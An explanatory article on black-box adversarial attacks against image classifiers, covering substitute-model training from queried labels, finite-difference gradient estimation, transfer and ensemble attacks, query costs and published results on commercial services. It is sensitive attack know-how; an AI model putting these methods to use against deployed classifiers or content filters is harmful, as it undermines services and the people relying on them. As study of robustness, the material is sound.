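# Black-box adversarial examples from substitute models and finite differences: how they work, what they cost and where they fail

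## Attacking a classifier through its answers alone

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. An image classifier, for instance, assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The altered picture usually looks unchanged to a person, but the classifier might label a tabby cat "fire engine". An attacker who has the classifier's internal weights can find such a picture with standard tools. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and finds one by submitting pictures and using the answers the classifier returns.

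An attacker who sees only a classifier's answers has two basic options. The first is to train a local imitation of the classifier (a *substitute*) on those answers, find a picture that fools the substitute, and hope that it also fools the original. The second is to make small changes to a picture, measure how the classifier's scores change, and use many such measurements to work out which changes would mislead it most. Both methods had been published by 2017, and attacks of this kind still work. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes query attacks as highly effective even when the attacker has no access to parameters, gradients or training data.

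### What counts as a success

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Inception-v3, a Google network used in many of these experiments, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1. The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people interpret as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Networks trained on ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, have 1,000 classes.

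An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A *targeted* attack must produce a specific wrong label, the target class, which the attacker chose in advance. Targeted attacks are strictly harder, and with 1,000 classes they can be much harder, because many classes are similar and an untargeted attack can succeed by reaching any of the similar ones. When Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) attacked a commercial service in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, they did not count relabelling a tabby cat as a Persian cat as a success. For targeted tests, experimenters often choose the target class at random, so that most attempts must produce a label with a clearly different meaning.

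The change also has to be small, and two measures of its size are common. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity distance is the size of the largest change to any single number. For example, if an image consists of three numbers that change by 0.03, −0.04 and 0, the L2 distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and the L-infinity distance is 0.04.

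The two measures can disagree badly on real images. Shifting all 268,203 numbers of an Inception picture by 0.05 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.05 and an L2 distance of about 26. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 by both measures, so it is a far smaller change by L2 but a far larger one by L-infinity. A success rate therefore means little without the measure used and the limit set on it, called the *perturbation bound* or epsilon (ε). In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) define the targeted task with an L-infinity bound. The attacker must change a given image by at most ε so that the classifier assigns it to a given target class. The paper sets ε at 0.05, which is nearly 13 of the 1/255 steps in which ordinary image files store colour values. Neither distance matches human eyesight perfectly,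 as Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Researchers use them because they are easy to compute and already standard.

### Three attacks for people who hold the model

Most black-box attacks imitate *white-box* attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the network and uses the gradient of a loss.

A loss is a number that grows as the network does worse. The usual one, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is a list as long as the image. Each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when one input number rises and the others stay fixed. If the entry for some red value is 2, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.02. An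 attacker adjusts the picture and holds the weights fixed, whereas training does the reverse. Back-propagation, which also makes training practical, computes all 268,203 entries in one backward pass through the network, but it needs the weights.

Why should tiny changes matter at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with a linear model, one that just multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up. If there are n inputs, the weights have average size m, and the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction its weight favours, the output shifts by ε·m·n. Put in an average weight of 0.001, a bound of 0.05 and 268,203 inputs, and the shift is about 13, which is enormous for a logit. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights are all of that size, coin-flip signs typically shift the output by about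 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen in them, and they built an attack on that guess, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The method uses a single gradient to move every input number by the full ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss L for the correct label y. A targeted attack instead moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss for the target class. At ε = 0.1, the method raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. This is good evidence that the network is nearly linear, at least close to the original picture.

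A network does bend, though, and one long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size α instead:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

After each step, PGD applies the projection Π, which moves any number that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit, and then recomputes the gradient. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. From these experiments on small images, they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. PGD became the standard method, and Ilyas and colleagues later ran the same loop with an estimated gradient instead of the true one.

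Both of these methods spend a fixed allowance of change. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and asked for the least change that works:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The attack looks for the smallest change δ that raises the logit Z of the target class t above every other logit, while keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. It does this by minimizing the size of δ plus a second term, the Carlini–Wagner loss, multiplied by a constant c. With κ at zero, the loss stops falling once the target logit equals the highest of the others. A larger κ requires a wider margin, which helps when the picture must also fool another model. The constant c sets how much a wrong label counts relative to a visible change, and its best value isn't known in advance. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of their attack,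 they tried 20 values of c for each image and took 10,000 gradient steps at each, or 200,000 gradients in all. That is manageable when the attacker can compute each gradient with one backward pass on their own hardware.

Without the model's weights, an attacker can't compute the gradient directly but can still do every other calculation in these three methods. The gradient doesn't have to be exact. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, an attack that estimates the gradient one input number at a time, point out that FGSM uses only the gradient's signs.

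### How good is a borrowed gradient?

An attacker who uses another model's gradient, or a rough estimate, needs some way to express how wrong it is. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two gradients g and h:

$$\cos(g,h) = \frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|_2\,\|h\|_2}$$

The cosine between the true gradient g and the attacker's gradient h is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their L2 lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. Over a short step of fixed L2 length, the cosine is the fraction of the best possible rise in loss that the attacker gets by following h instead of g, so a cosine of 0.3 gives 30% of that rise. *RobustBlack* (2024), a test of black-box attacks against modern defences, averages the cosine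 over 1,000 ImageNet pictures for each pairing of the attacker's model with an attacked one.

By chance, two vectors in many dimensions would have a cosine very close to zero. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives a short proof. We can fix one vector and rotate the axes so that it lies along the first, then draw the other at random from all directions and scale it to length 1. The cosine between them is now the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d. A typical cosine is therefore about 1/√d in size. In three dimensions that is 0.58, which is why the result feels wrong to anyone who pictures arrows in a room. In 268,203 dimensions it is 0.0019, which puts the angle about a tenth of a degree from a right angle.

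A cosine of 0.1 between the gradients of two networks is therefore about fifty times the size chance would typically produce. In practice this is somewhat less impressive, because gradients of image networks share structure, such as similar entries for neighbouring pixels, and so are not random draws from all directions. The same arithmetic explains why coin-flip noise had so little effect on the linear model above. A single random direction captures around 0.2% of the available rise in loss, so an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient's direction has to obtain that information somehow.

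### What the attacker sees, and what it costs

How much one query reveals depends on the interface. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues distinguished the cases that matter for real services. Chen and colleagues had already named the most restrictive case, the "no-box" setting, in which the attacker cannot query the classifier at all.

| What comes back | Example |
|---|---|
| Scores for every class | A research network behind a query interface, all 1,000 probabilities visible |
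| Scores for the top k classes | Google Cloud Vision in 2018: a varying number of labels, with confidence scores that did not add up to 1 |
| Labels only, one or several in order | Google Photos in 2018: tags without scores |
| Nothing | The attacker has example pictures and their correct labels, and no access to the attacked model |

Scores help an attacker greatly because they change before the label does. If the probability of "tabby cat" falls from 0.93 to 0.92, the attacker learns that the last change helped. An attacker who sees only the label learns nothing until it flips. Label-only attacks exist, but Javeri and colleagues note that score-based attacks typically need fewer queries and succeed more often. An attacker who gets no answers at all can only build adversarial examples on another model and hope that they *transfer*, meaning that they also fool the attacked model. According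 to the review *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), transfer attracts so much research because it requires no interaction with the attacked model.

For the rest of the table, the natural measure of an attack is the number of queries it makes. Ilyas and colleagues left running time out of their 2017 threat model, reasoning that it mostly reflects the attacker's hardware. A better machine can't speed up the queries, and the service may limit their rate, answer slowly or charge for them. The example in the 2018 paper is a Clarifai interface for detecting indecent images, which cost upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 calls after the first 2,500. At that rate a million queries cost about $2,400, and a wasteful attack could use that many on one picture. The price is long out of date, and some attackers pay nothing. Someone who has taken a self-driving car apart, for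 example, can feed its camera system as many images as they like. But against a hosted service, the number of queries determines whether an attack is practical outside research.

### The complaint of 2017

In 2017, Ilyas and colleagues criticized the existing black-box methods as "either unreliable or query-inefficient". They considered substitutes unreliable because adversarial examples made on a substitute are less effective against the attacked model and sometimes fail altogether. The inefficient method was *coordinate* finite differences, which estimates the slope for each input number separately by changing that number slightly and reading the scores again. At two queries per number, one complete gradient for Inception-v3 takes 536,406 queries, or nearly 1,300 dollars at the Clarifai price, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. ZOO has ways to reduce the number of queries, but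 Ilyas and colleagues still estimated that it needs millions per ImageNet picture.

They were proposing a replacement, so they were not neutral judges. They also objected only to finite differences taken along one input number at a time. Their own method uses finite differences too, but measures slopes along random directions.

Substitute models are unreliable and finite differences are inefficient, and these faults limit an attacker in different ways. Suppose examples made on a substitute fool the attacked model one time in ten. Once the substitute exists, each try takes one query, so an attacker who has many photographs and doesn't mind which one works can expect a success after about ten queries. An attacker who needs one particular photograph to be classified as one particular class may never succeed, and making more queries does not obviously help. With finite differences, an attacker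 who can read accurate scores and keeps measuring will get a usable gradient of the attacked model itself, without relying on transfer. The only question is whether they can make enough queries.

Training a substitute also takes queries. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues estimated that substitutes and finite differences both need on the order of millions of queries for a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier. If so, substitutes share the high query count of finite differences in addition to having their own weakness.

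## Training a substitute from the attacked model's labels

The experiments that made substitutes well known used far fewer queries than an estimate of millions would suggest. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, introduced the method and reported fooling two commercial classifiers after only 800 queries to each. The paper appeared at a security conference in 2017. Attackers had used stand-in models before, but they first had to collect and label a large training set. Papernot and colleagues removed that requirement by using the attacked model to label the data.

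### The training loop

The attacker starts with a small set of pictures that resemble the classifier's normal input. For a classifier of handwritten digits, ten images of each digit are enough. The attacker also picks an architecture for the substitute, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. They don't know the attacked model's architecture, but they know it classifies images, so a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, is a sensible choice. They send each picture to the attacked model, record the label it returns, and train the substitute on these pairs.

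After training on a hundred pictures, one of Papernot and colleagues' substitutes labelled only 18.7% of test digits correctly, when guessing would give 10%. The attacker needs to query more pictures but can't query every possible one, because there are about 10^1888 grey images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels. Papernot and colleagues tried random noise, but the substitutes failed to learn from it. They think this is because noise doesn't resemble real inputs, so the labels give little information about where the boundary between 3s and 8s lies.

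A later experiment supports that explanation. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) tested an older method that queries random points and then points between them. The method used 102,400 queries and received full probabilities, not just labels. Its substitute matched the attacked model on random inputs better than the substitutes from the other methods tested, but its agreement score on real digits was 6.3%, and only 1.1% of its targeted adversarial examples transferred.

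Papernot and colleagues instead made new pictures by altering the ones they already had, a technique they called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation:

$$S_{\rho+1} = \big\{\,x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(J_F(x)[\tilde O(x)]\big) : x \in S_\rho\,\big\} \cup S_\rho$$

Here S_ρ is the set of pictures after ρ rounds, F is the substitute and Õ(x) is the attacked model's label for picture x. The Jacobian J_F(x) has one row per class and one column per pixel, and each entry is the rate at which the substitute's output for that class changes as that pixel gets brighter. The square bracket selects the row for the attacked model's label. As in FGSM, only the sign of each entry is used, so every pixel changes by the same amount λ, which was 0.1 in most of the experiments. If the substitute's output for "3" rises steeply with one pixel and barely rises with another, both pixels get brighter by 0.1.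 The union with S_ρ keeps the old pictures in the set.

The attacker chooses new pictures along directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly, because approximating the function there takes more examples. They label these pictures by querying the attacked model, retrain the substitute from scratch and repeat the process. After a few rounds, they run an ordinary white-box attack, usually FGSM, on the substitute and submit the resulting pictures to the attacked model.

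With a plus sign, the formula moves a picture in the direction that makes the substitute more confident of the current label, at least initially away from the boundary. Juuti and colleagues restated the step with the gradient of the loss, as did Moshruba and Parsa (2026) in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* That loss falls as the label's probability rises, so its gradient has the opposite sign at every pixel, and their version moves towards the boundary. Papernot and colleagues' own refinement covers both directions by flipping the sign of λ every three rounds. After nine rounds, the substitute's agreement with a neural network on test digits rose from 78% to 89%. They suggest a different reason for the gain, that repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of the valid range, where clipping cancels the change.

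### Counting the queries

Each round doubles the substitute's training set. The attacker keeps the labels from earlier rounds and queries the attacked model only for the new pictures, so the total number of queries equals the final size of the set, n·2^ρ for n starting pictures and ρ rounds. Starting with 100 pictures, six rounds take 100 × 64 = 6,400 queries, and ten rounds take 102,400.

To stop the doubling, Papernot and colleagues used reservoir sampling, a way of drawing a fixed number of items at random from a list so that each item has an equal chance. The first σ rounds proceed as before. In each later round the attacker alters and queries only κ randomly chosen pictures, so the total becomes

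$$n\cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa\,(\rho-\sigma)$$

With n = 100, σ = 3, κ = 400 and ρ = 10, this takes 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. Discarding pictures loses some accuracy. When Papernot and colleagues added reservoir sampling to the alternating sign, the substitute's agreement fell from 89% to 83%, which is still better than the plain method.

### Digits, traffic signs and two commercial services

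The main test used MetaMind, an online service that trained neural networks on its customers' data. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and 36 hours later the service gave them access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They could not see its architecture, its weights or how the service had trained it. They then trained one substitute from 150 images in the MNIST test set and another from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. They used the trackpad digits to check that the attack didn't depend on having data from the same source as the attacked model.

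They repeated the attack on digit classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained automatically, and on their own network for recognising 43 kinds of German road sign. Each time, they applied FGSM to 10,000 test images and counted how many the attacked model mislabelled. Some of the substitutes were logistic regressions, which have no hidden layers and pass one weighted sum of the pixels per class through a softmax.

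| Attacked model | Starting pictures | Queries | Substitute | Mislabelled at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, digits | 150 from MNIST | 9,600 | Neural network | 84.24% |
| MetaMind, digits | 100 handmade | 6,400 | Neural network | 78.72% |
| Own network, traffic signs | 500 or 1,000 | 32,000 or 64,000 | Neural networks | 64.24–69.03% |
| Amazon, digits | 100 from MNIST | 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% |
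| Amazon, digits | 100 from MNIST | 800 | Neural network | 87.44% |
| Google, digits | 100 from MNIST | 800 | Logistic regression | 88.94% |
| Google, digits | 100 from MNIST | 2,000 | Logistic regression, both refinements | 97.72% |

The best-known MetaMind result, 84.24%, is usually quoted with 6,400 queries, but it took 9,600, which is 50% more. Papernot and colleagues write the 6,400 as 100 × 2⁶, which fits the attack that started from 100 handmade digits. The 84.24% result started from 150 pictures, and doubling those six times gives 9,600. The totals for traffic signs in the table come from the same doubling rule.

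All these attacks were untargeted, and the attacker had little control over the wrong label. At ε = 0.25, MetaMind's classifier labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s. As ε grew, it labelled most digits of every kind as 4s or 8s. The percentages include images that the attacked models would have got wrong anyway, about 5% for MetaMind and 8% for Amazon and Google.

The Amazon result is the most striking but probably the least informative, because the attack used one logistic regression against another. Papernot and colleagues learned afterwards from Amazon's documentation that the service trained logistic regressions. A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), reports that when five logistic regressions were trained on separate portions of MNIST, more than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between any two. For neural networks, the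 lowest figure was 49%. Google never disclosed its technique, but Papernot and colleagues suspected that it used a similarly simple model. The tests deserve credit for being properly blind, but the researchers had supplied the training data for every attacked model, and that data was about the easiest in the field.

### How large is a change of 0.3?

The bound of 0.3 is six times the 0.05 that later became common for ImageNet. On a digit, a perturbation within this bound can at worst turn the black background dark grey (0.3) and the white ink light grey (0.7), which leaves the digit legible. In a photograph, where an object and its background often differ by less than 0.6, a perturbation of the same size could erase the outline completely.

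Transfer falls off quickly below that size. Papernot and colleagues found that 85% of examples transferred to their own digit network at ε = 0.5, but only 22% at ε = 0.25. The 85% is weak evidence for the method, because at 0.5 an attacker can turn the whole picture mid-grey without using a substitute. When Juuti and colleagues repeated the attack at about 0.25, 24.4% of FGSM examples transferred, while random noise of the same size changed the label on 7.5% of images. The substitute therefore did supply information about the attacked model, but much less than the headline numbers suggest.

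The traffic-sign result is stronger than ε = 0.3 suggests, because Papernot and colleagues had rescaled those images by their standard deviation, which makes ε 0.3 standard deviations. Values between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the change was at most 0.15 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. About two thirds of the examples still transferred.

### Does the substitute have to be accurate?

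Papernot and colleagues concluded that a substitute's accuracy is not strongly correlated with how well its adversarial examples transfer. The two MetaMind substitutes labelled only 81% and 67% of test digits correctly, at a time when good digit classifiers were nearly perfect. Among the traffic-sign substitutes, the one that started from 500 pictures had 60% accuracy and the two that started from 1,000 had 71%, but examples made on the 500-picture substitute transferred as well or better.

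This makes sense because FGSM takes only one sign per pixel from the substitute. A substitute can get many labels wrong and still have slopes that point the right way near a given picture. Papernot and colleagues compared the signs and found that the substitute and the attacked model agreed more often than chance, especially at pixels in the middle of the image, and that agreement grew with each round. Agreement doesn't have to be far above chance. If two lists of signs agree on a share p of the pixels, the cosine between them is 2p − 1. Agreement on 55% of pixels gives a cosine of 0.10, while two random lists of 784 signs would typically give about 0.036.

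The share of inputs on which the substitute and the attacked model give the same label seems a better target than accuracy. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls this share fidelity and treats it as a measure of how well the attacker has copied the decision boundaries. *Breaking TinyML* (2026), which studies attacks on compressed networks that run on very small devices, claims that 82–84% agreement is enough for adversarial examples to transfer.

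A substitute's agreement with the attacked model on ordinary pictures is a poor guide to how well its adversarial examples transfer. Juuti and colleagues trained two traffic-sign substitutes with about 110,000 queries each. One used gradient-sign steps to make its queries, and the other randomly shifted the colours of the starting pictures. The colour-shifted substitute had a much higher agreement score, 64% against 40%, but only about 10% of its targeted examples transferred, compared with 59% for the gradient-sign substitute. In Moshruba and Parsa's experiments, a digit substitute agreed with the attacked network on 96% of test images, but only 11% of its targeted examples transferred. An attacker can find out whether a substitute is good enough by submitting some of its adversarial examples to the attacked model and counting how many succeed.

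### Does the architecture matter?

Papernot and colleagues attacked a digit network with nine substitutes at ε = 0.4, and between 43.48% and 75.74% of the examples transferred, depending on the substitute. This comparison only partly supports their claim that the substitute's architecture has a limited impact on transfer.

The best of the nine substitutes had exactly the same architecture as the attacked network, which a real attacker would have to guess. The five other substitutes with convolutional layers scored between 61% and 66%, although they differed in depth, in width and in one case in the type of unit. The three without convolutional layers scored 43% to 54%. Overall, choosing the wrong family of network lowered the score by 10 to 20 percentage points and matching the architecture exactly raised it by about 10, but other differences within the right family hardly mattered. Juuti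 and colleagues also found that matching the architecture improves transfer.

Choosing the right model family was easy in 2016, when nearly every good image classifier was convolutional. Experiments on these small digit networks can't establish why an adversarial example may fool one model but not a model from a different family.

### Labels only, and one bill per model

The method still has two advantages. First, it needs only the predicted label, so a service can't stop the attack by hiding or rounding its scores. Papernot and colleagues discarded the probabilities that Amazon's service returned. Scores do help, though, and when Juuti and colleagues trained digit substitutes on 500 real images without augmentation, 48% of untargeted examples transferred using labels, compared with 65% using probabilities. Second, a substitute has usable gradients even if a defence has flattened those of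 the attacked model.

The second advantage is that the attacker trains the substitute once and can then use it on any number of images. With the handmade digits, the attacker used 6,400 queries for training and 10,000 to submit the finished examples, and obtained 7,872 mislabelled images, or roughly two queries per success. Coordinate finite differences would need 1,568 queries for one gradient on the same 784-pixel images, so the 6,400 training queries would be enough for four gradients.

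An attacker altering a single picture gets no benefit from this, since training the substitute takes as many queries for one picture as for ten thousand. In *Contract And Conquer*, Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) instead train new substitutes for every picture. They take the 299 images most similar to it from a pool of 10,000, query the attacked model for their labels, train a small network on them and attack that network. If the result doesn't fool the attacked model, they add it to the training set with its correct label, shrink the search region around it and train again. Using labels only, they fooled a standard ImageNet network on all 100 test pictures, with an average of 488 queries each. That average mostly reflects a limit of about 500, because the program uses any leftover queries to look for a smaller change. The changes were still large, averaging 0.153 in L-infinity distance. At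 488 queries per picture, a thousand pictures would need nearly half a million queries.

Chistyakova and Pautov also prove that their attack must succeed within a fixed number of rounds. The proof assumes that the substitute fits all its training labels by a clear margin, that its slopes are bounded, and that the white-box attack on the substitute succeeds every time. The last assumption is very strong. The search region keeps shrinking around a picture that the substitute has just learned to label correctly, and a function with bounded slopes can't change its label inside a small enough region. So if the attacked model isn't fooled for enough rounds, the attack on the substitute must fail too, and the guarantee no longer applies. Chistyakova and Pautov plan to reduce their reliance on this assumption in future work.

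### Choosing better queries

The original loop wastes many of its queries. Juuti and colleagues ran it for ten rounds on MNIST, using 102,400 queries in all, and found that agreement on random inputs stopped improving after 6,400. They attribute this to the sign step, which moves each picture towards the nearest other class. If the substitute has changed little since the last round, the new pictures nearly duplicate old ones. Their alternative picks a wrong class at random for each new picture and moves towards it in several small steps, which spreads the queries over more of the boundaries.

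They also tuned the substitute's training by cross-validation, testing different learning rates and training times on held-out portions of the starting pictures. With ε of about 0.25 and a multi-step attack on the substitute, 56% of untargeted and 11% of targeted examples transferred under the original recipe. Tuning alone raised these rates to 77% and 28%, and the new way of choosing queries, with a larger step, raised them to 88% and 39%. Most of the improvement therefore came from tuning, which required no additional queries.

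Li, Yi and Zhang (2018), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning*, changed how the attacker chooses which pictures to send to the attacked model for labelling. They used active learning, which means requesting labels only where they will improve the substitute most. In each round, they generate many candidate pictures with a strong white-box attack, such as Carlini and Wagner's, and rank them by how uncertain the substitute is about each. They also rank them by distance from the nearest picture already in the training set, because the most uncertain candidates tend to cluster in one region. They then query only the ten with the best combined rank.

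On MNIST this reduced the attacked model's accuracy on adversarial examples to 10% after 600 queries. Selecting by uncertainty alone took more than 1,600, and Papernot and colleagues' method took more than 10,000. The reported saving is larger on CIFAR-10, at 400 queries compared with more than 25,600.

The CIFAR-10 figure is hard to believe without a replication. Li and colleagues also tried the same white-box attack without selecting pictures, and the attacked model still had 34% accuracy after 25,600 queries. It would be strange if a substitute learned so much more from 400 selected pictures than from 25,600 unselected ones. Moshruba and Parsa's results from October 2026 add to the doubt. They compared ordinary networks with spiking ones, which pass signals as discrete pulses, and their results for the ordinary networks amount to a careful rerun of the older attacks. Each attack started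 from 100 pictures, made 102,400 queries and used only labels, with a substitute that had the same architecture as the attacked network.

| Data | Way of making queries | Same label on test images | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Sign step | 96.1% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| MNIST digits | Random target class | 98.4% | 71.2% | 50.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, grey pictures of clothes | Sign step | 77.5% | 84.0% | 27.9% |
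| Fashion-MNIST | Random target class | 80.7% | 85.5% | 53.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Sign step | 24.4% | 43.7% | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Random target class | 24.9% | 50.5% | 4.7% |

The first row is close to the 56% and 11% that Juuti and colleagues had measured eight years earlier, so the results on digits seem reliable. Choosing a random target class again helps a lot with targeted attacks on simple images. Nothing worked well on colour photographs. The substitutes agreed with the attacked network on only a quarter of labels, whereas Li and colleagues had reported 84% agreement on the same dataset after 25,600 queries with a plain gradient-sign method. They used deeper networks, which may account for part of the gap. But a hundred photographs contain very little information about what cats and lorries look like in general, and altering their pixels a thousand times doesn't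 add much.

Some newer work therefore replaces the starting pictures. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), the attacker uses an image generator to make a large, varied set of realistic pictures and pre-trains the substitute on them. The attacker then sends an equal number from each class to the attacked model, one query per picture, and finishes training the substitute on the returned labels. An attacker with such a generator no longer has to expand a hundred examples into a hundred thousand.

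On ImageNet, the original recipe would need 1.28 million queries, in line with the estimate of millions. It would start with ten pictures for each of 1,000 classes, or 10,000 in total, and double that set seven times. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that even this many queries might not produce a useful substitute.

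## Why examples made on one model fail on another

An attacker can avoid training an ImageNet substitute by downloading a network already trained on ImageNet. A *surrogate* is any model that the attacker has a full copy of and uses in place of the attacked model. Unlike a substitute, a downloaded network was not trained on the attacked model's answers, so it requires no queries, but the attacker then depends entirely on transfer.

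### What a step on the surrogate does to the attacked model

Suppose the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient h for a picture and applies FGSM, which moves every input number by ε in the direction of h's sign. Let g be the attacked model's gradient for the same picture. If the attacked model's loss is nearly linear over that distance, it changes by

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_i g_i\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(h_i) = \varepsilon\Big(\sum_{\text{signs agree}}|g_i| - \sum_{\text{signs differ}}|g_i|\Big) = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1\,(2a-1)$$

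Here ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, and a is the share of that sum that comes from entries where g and h have the same sign. If g = (5, −3, 2) and all three entries of h are positive, the signs agree at the 5 and the 2, so a is 7/10 and the loss rises by ε(5 − 3 + 2) = 4ε. A white-box attacker, who can use g itself, would raise it by 10ε.

The factor 2a − 1 is the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the change of model. At a = 0.55 it is 0.1, so the attacker gets a tenth of the effect and needs roughly ten times the ε to make up for it. At a = 0.5 the step does nothing, and below that it makes the attacked model more confident in the correct label. If the label changes once the loss has risen by some amount m, then for a above 0.5 the example transfers when

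$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{m}{\|g\|_1\,(2a-1)}$$

If a white-box attacker could flip a picture's label with ε = 0.004, an attacker using a surrogate with a = 0.55 needs about 0.04, which is within the usual bound of 0.05. If the white-box attacker needs 0.01, the attacker using the same surrogate needs 0.1, which exceeds the bound, so the attack fails. The attack can therefore succeed on one picture and fail on another even when the surrogate matches the attacked model equally well on both.

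Demontis, Melis and colleagues used the same kind of linear approximation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) to derive an upper bound on the success of a transfer attack. They found that transfer depends on the size of the attacked model's gradient and on how well the surrogate's gradient aligns with it, which correspond to ‖g‖₁ and a above. It also depends on how irregular the surrogate's loss is, which the one-step formula leaves out. A complex network's loss can have small peaks that depend on chance features of its training data. An attack that takes many steps may climb one of these peaks and stop there, but a model trained on different data may not have that peak, even if its architecture is the same. In their tests on digits, faces and Android malware, simpler surrogates typically produced examples that transferred better.

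Demontis and colleagues also recommend against looking for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. Such a change moves the example just past the surrogate's decision boundary, so if the attacked model's boundary is slightly further out, that model still classifies the example correctly. The example is more likely to transfer if the attacker uses the full perturbation allowed to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

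### Five ImageNet networks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) ran the first large test of transfer on ImageNet in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They downloaded five convolutional networks: GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet. They picked 100 photographs that all five classified correctly and, for each one, chose by hand a target class whose meaning was far from that of the true class. They made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on the others.

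They measured the size of a change as its root mean square on the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files. A value of 23 means that a typical colour value moved by 23 steps, or 0.09 on the 0-to-1 scale. The later bound of 0.05 limits this measure to 12.75, so most of these pictures changed far more than current tests allow.

| How the examples were made | Root-mean-square change | Untargeted: still classified correctly by a different network | Targeted: given the chosen class by a different network |
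|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | about 24 | 67–86% | 0% |
| One surrogate, small change | 1.2–1.6 | 84–100% | |
| One surrogate | about 23 | 5–39% | 0–4% |
| One surrogate, larger change | about 31 | | 0–5% |
| Four surrogates together | about 17 | 0–6% | |
| Four surrogates together | about 30 | | 11–46% |

The small changes fooled the surrogate every time but hardly ever fooled the other networks, which is consistent with the advice of Demontis and colleagues. At a change of size 23, most untargeted examples transferred. Random noise of the same size left at least two thirds of the pictures correctly classified, so the surrogate's gradient helped. Taking more steps on the surrogate did not improve transfer. The other networks correctly classified an average of about 18% of pictures after a single step along the gradient and 20% after a hundred steps of optimization, although the hundred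 steps fooled the surrogate more often.

Targeted examples rarely transferred. The surrogate they were made on always classified them as the chosen class, but other networks did so at most 4% of the time. Increasing the size of the change to 31 raised that maximum only to 5%.

Liu and colleagues then attacked several networks at once, which is called an *ensemble* attack. They averaged the probabilities from k surrogates and looked for a picture x′ to which the average assigns the target class t:

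$$\min_{x'}\; -\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,J_i(x')_t\Big)+\lambda\,d(x',x)$$

J_i(x′)_t is the probability that surrogate i assigns to the target class. The weights α_i add up to 1 and were equal here. The last term penalizes distance from the original image, but Liu and colleagues set λ to zero and controlled the size of the change through the step size. They used four networks as surrogates and kept the fifth for testing. The fifth network assigned between 11% and 46% of the targeted examples to the target class, compared with at most 5% of examples made on one surrogate with an equally large change, so a larger change can't explain the improvement.

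The range from 11% to 46% probably reflects how closely the fifth network was related to the surrogates. The three ResNets scored 38%, 43% and 46%, each with two other ResNets among its four surrogates. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, which had no close relatives among the surrogates, scored 24% and 11%. An attacker who knows nothing about the attacked model should expect a result closer to the lower figures.

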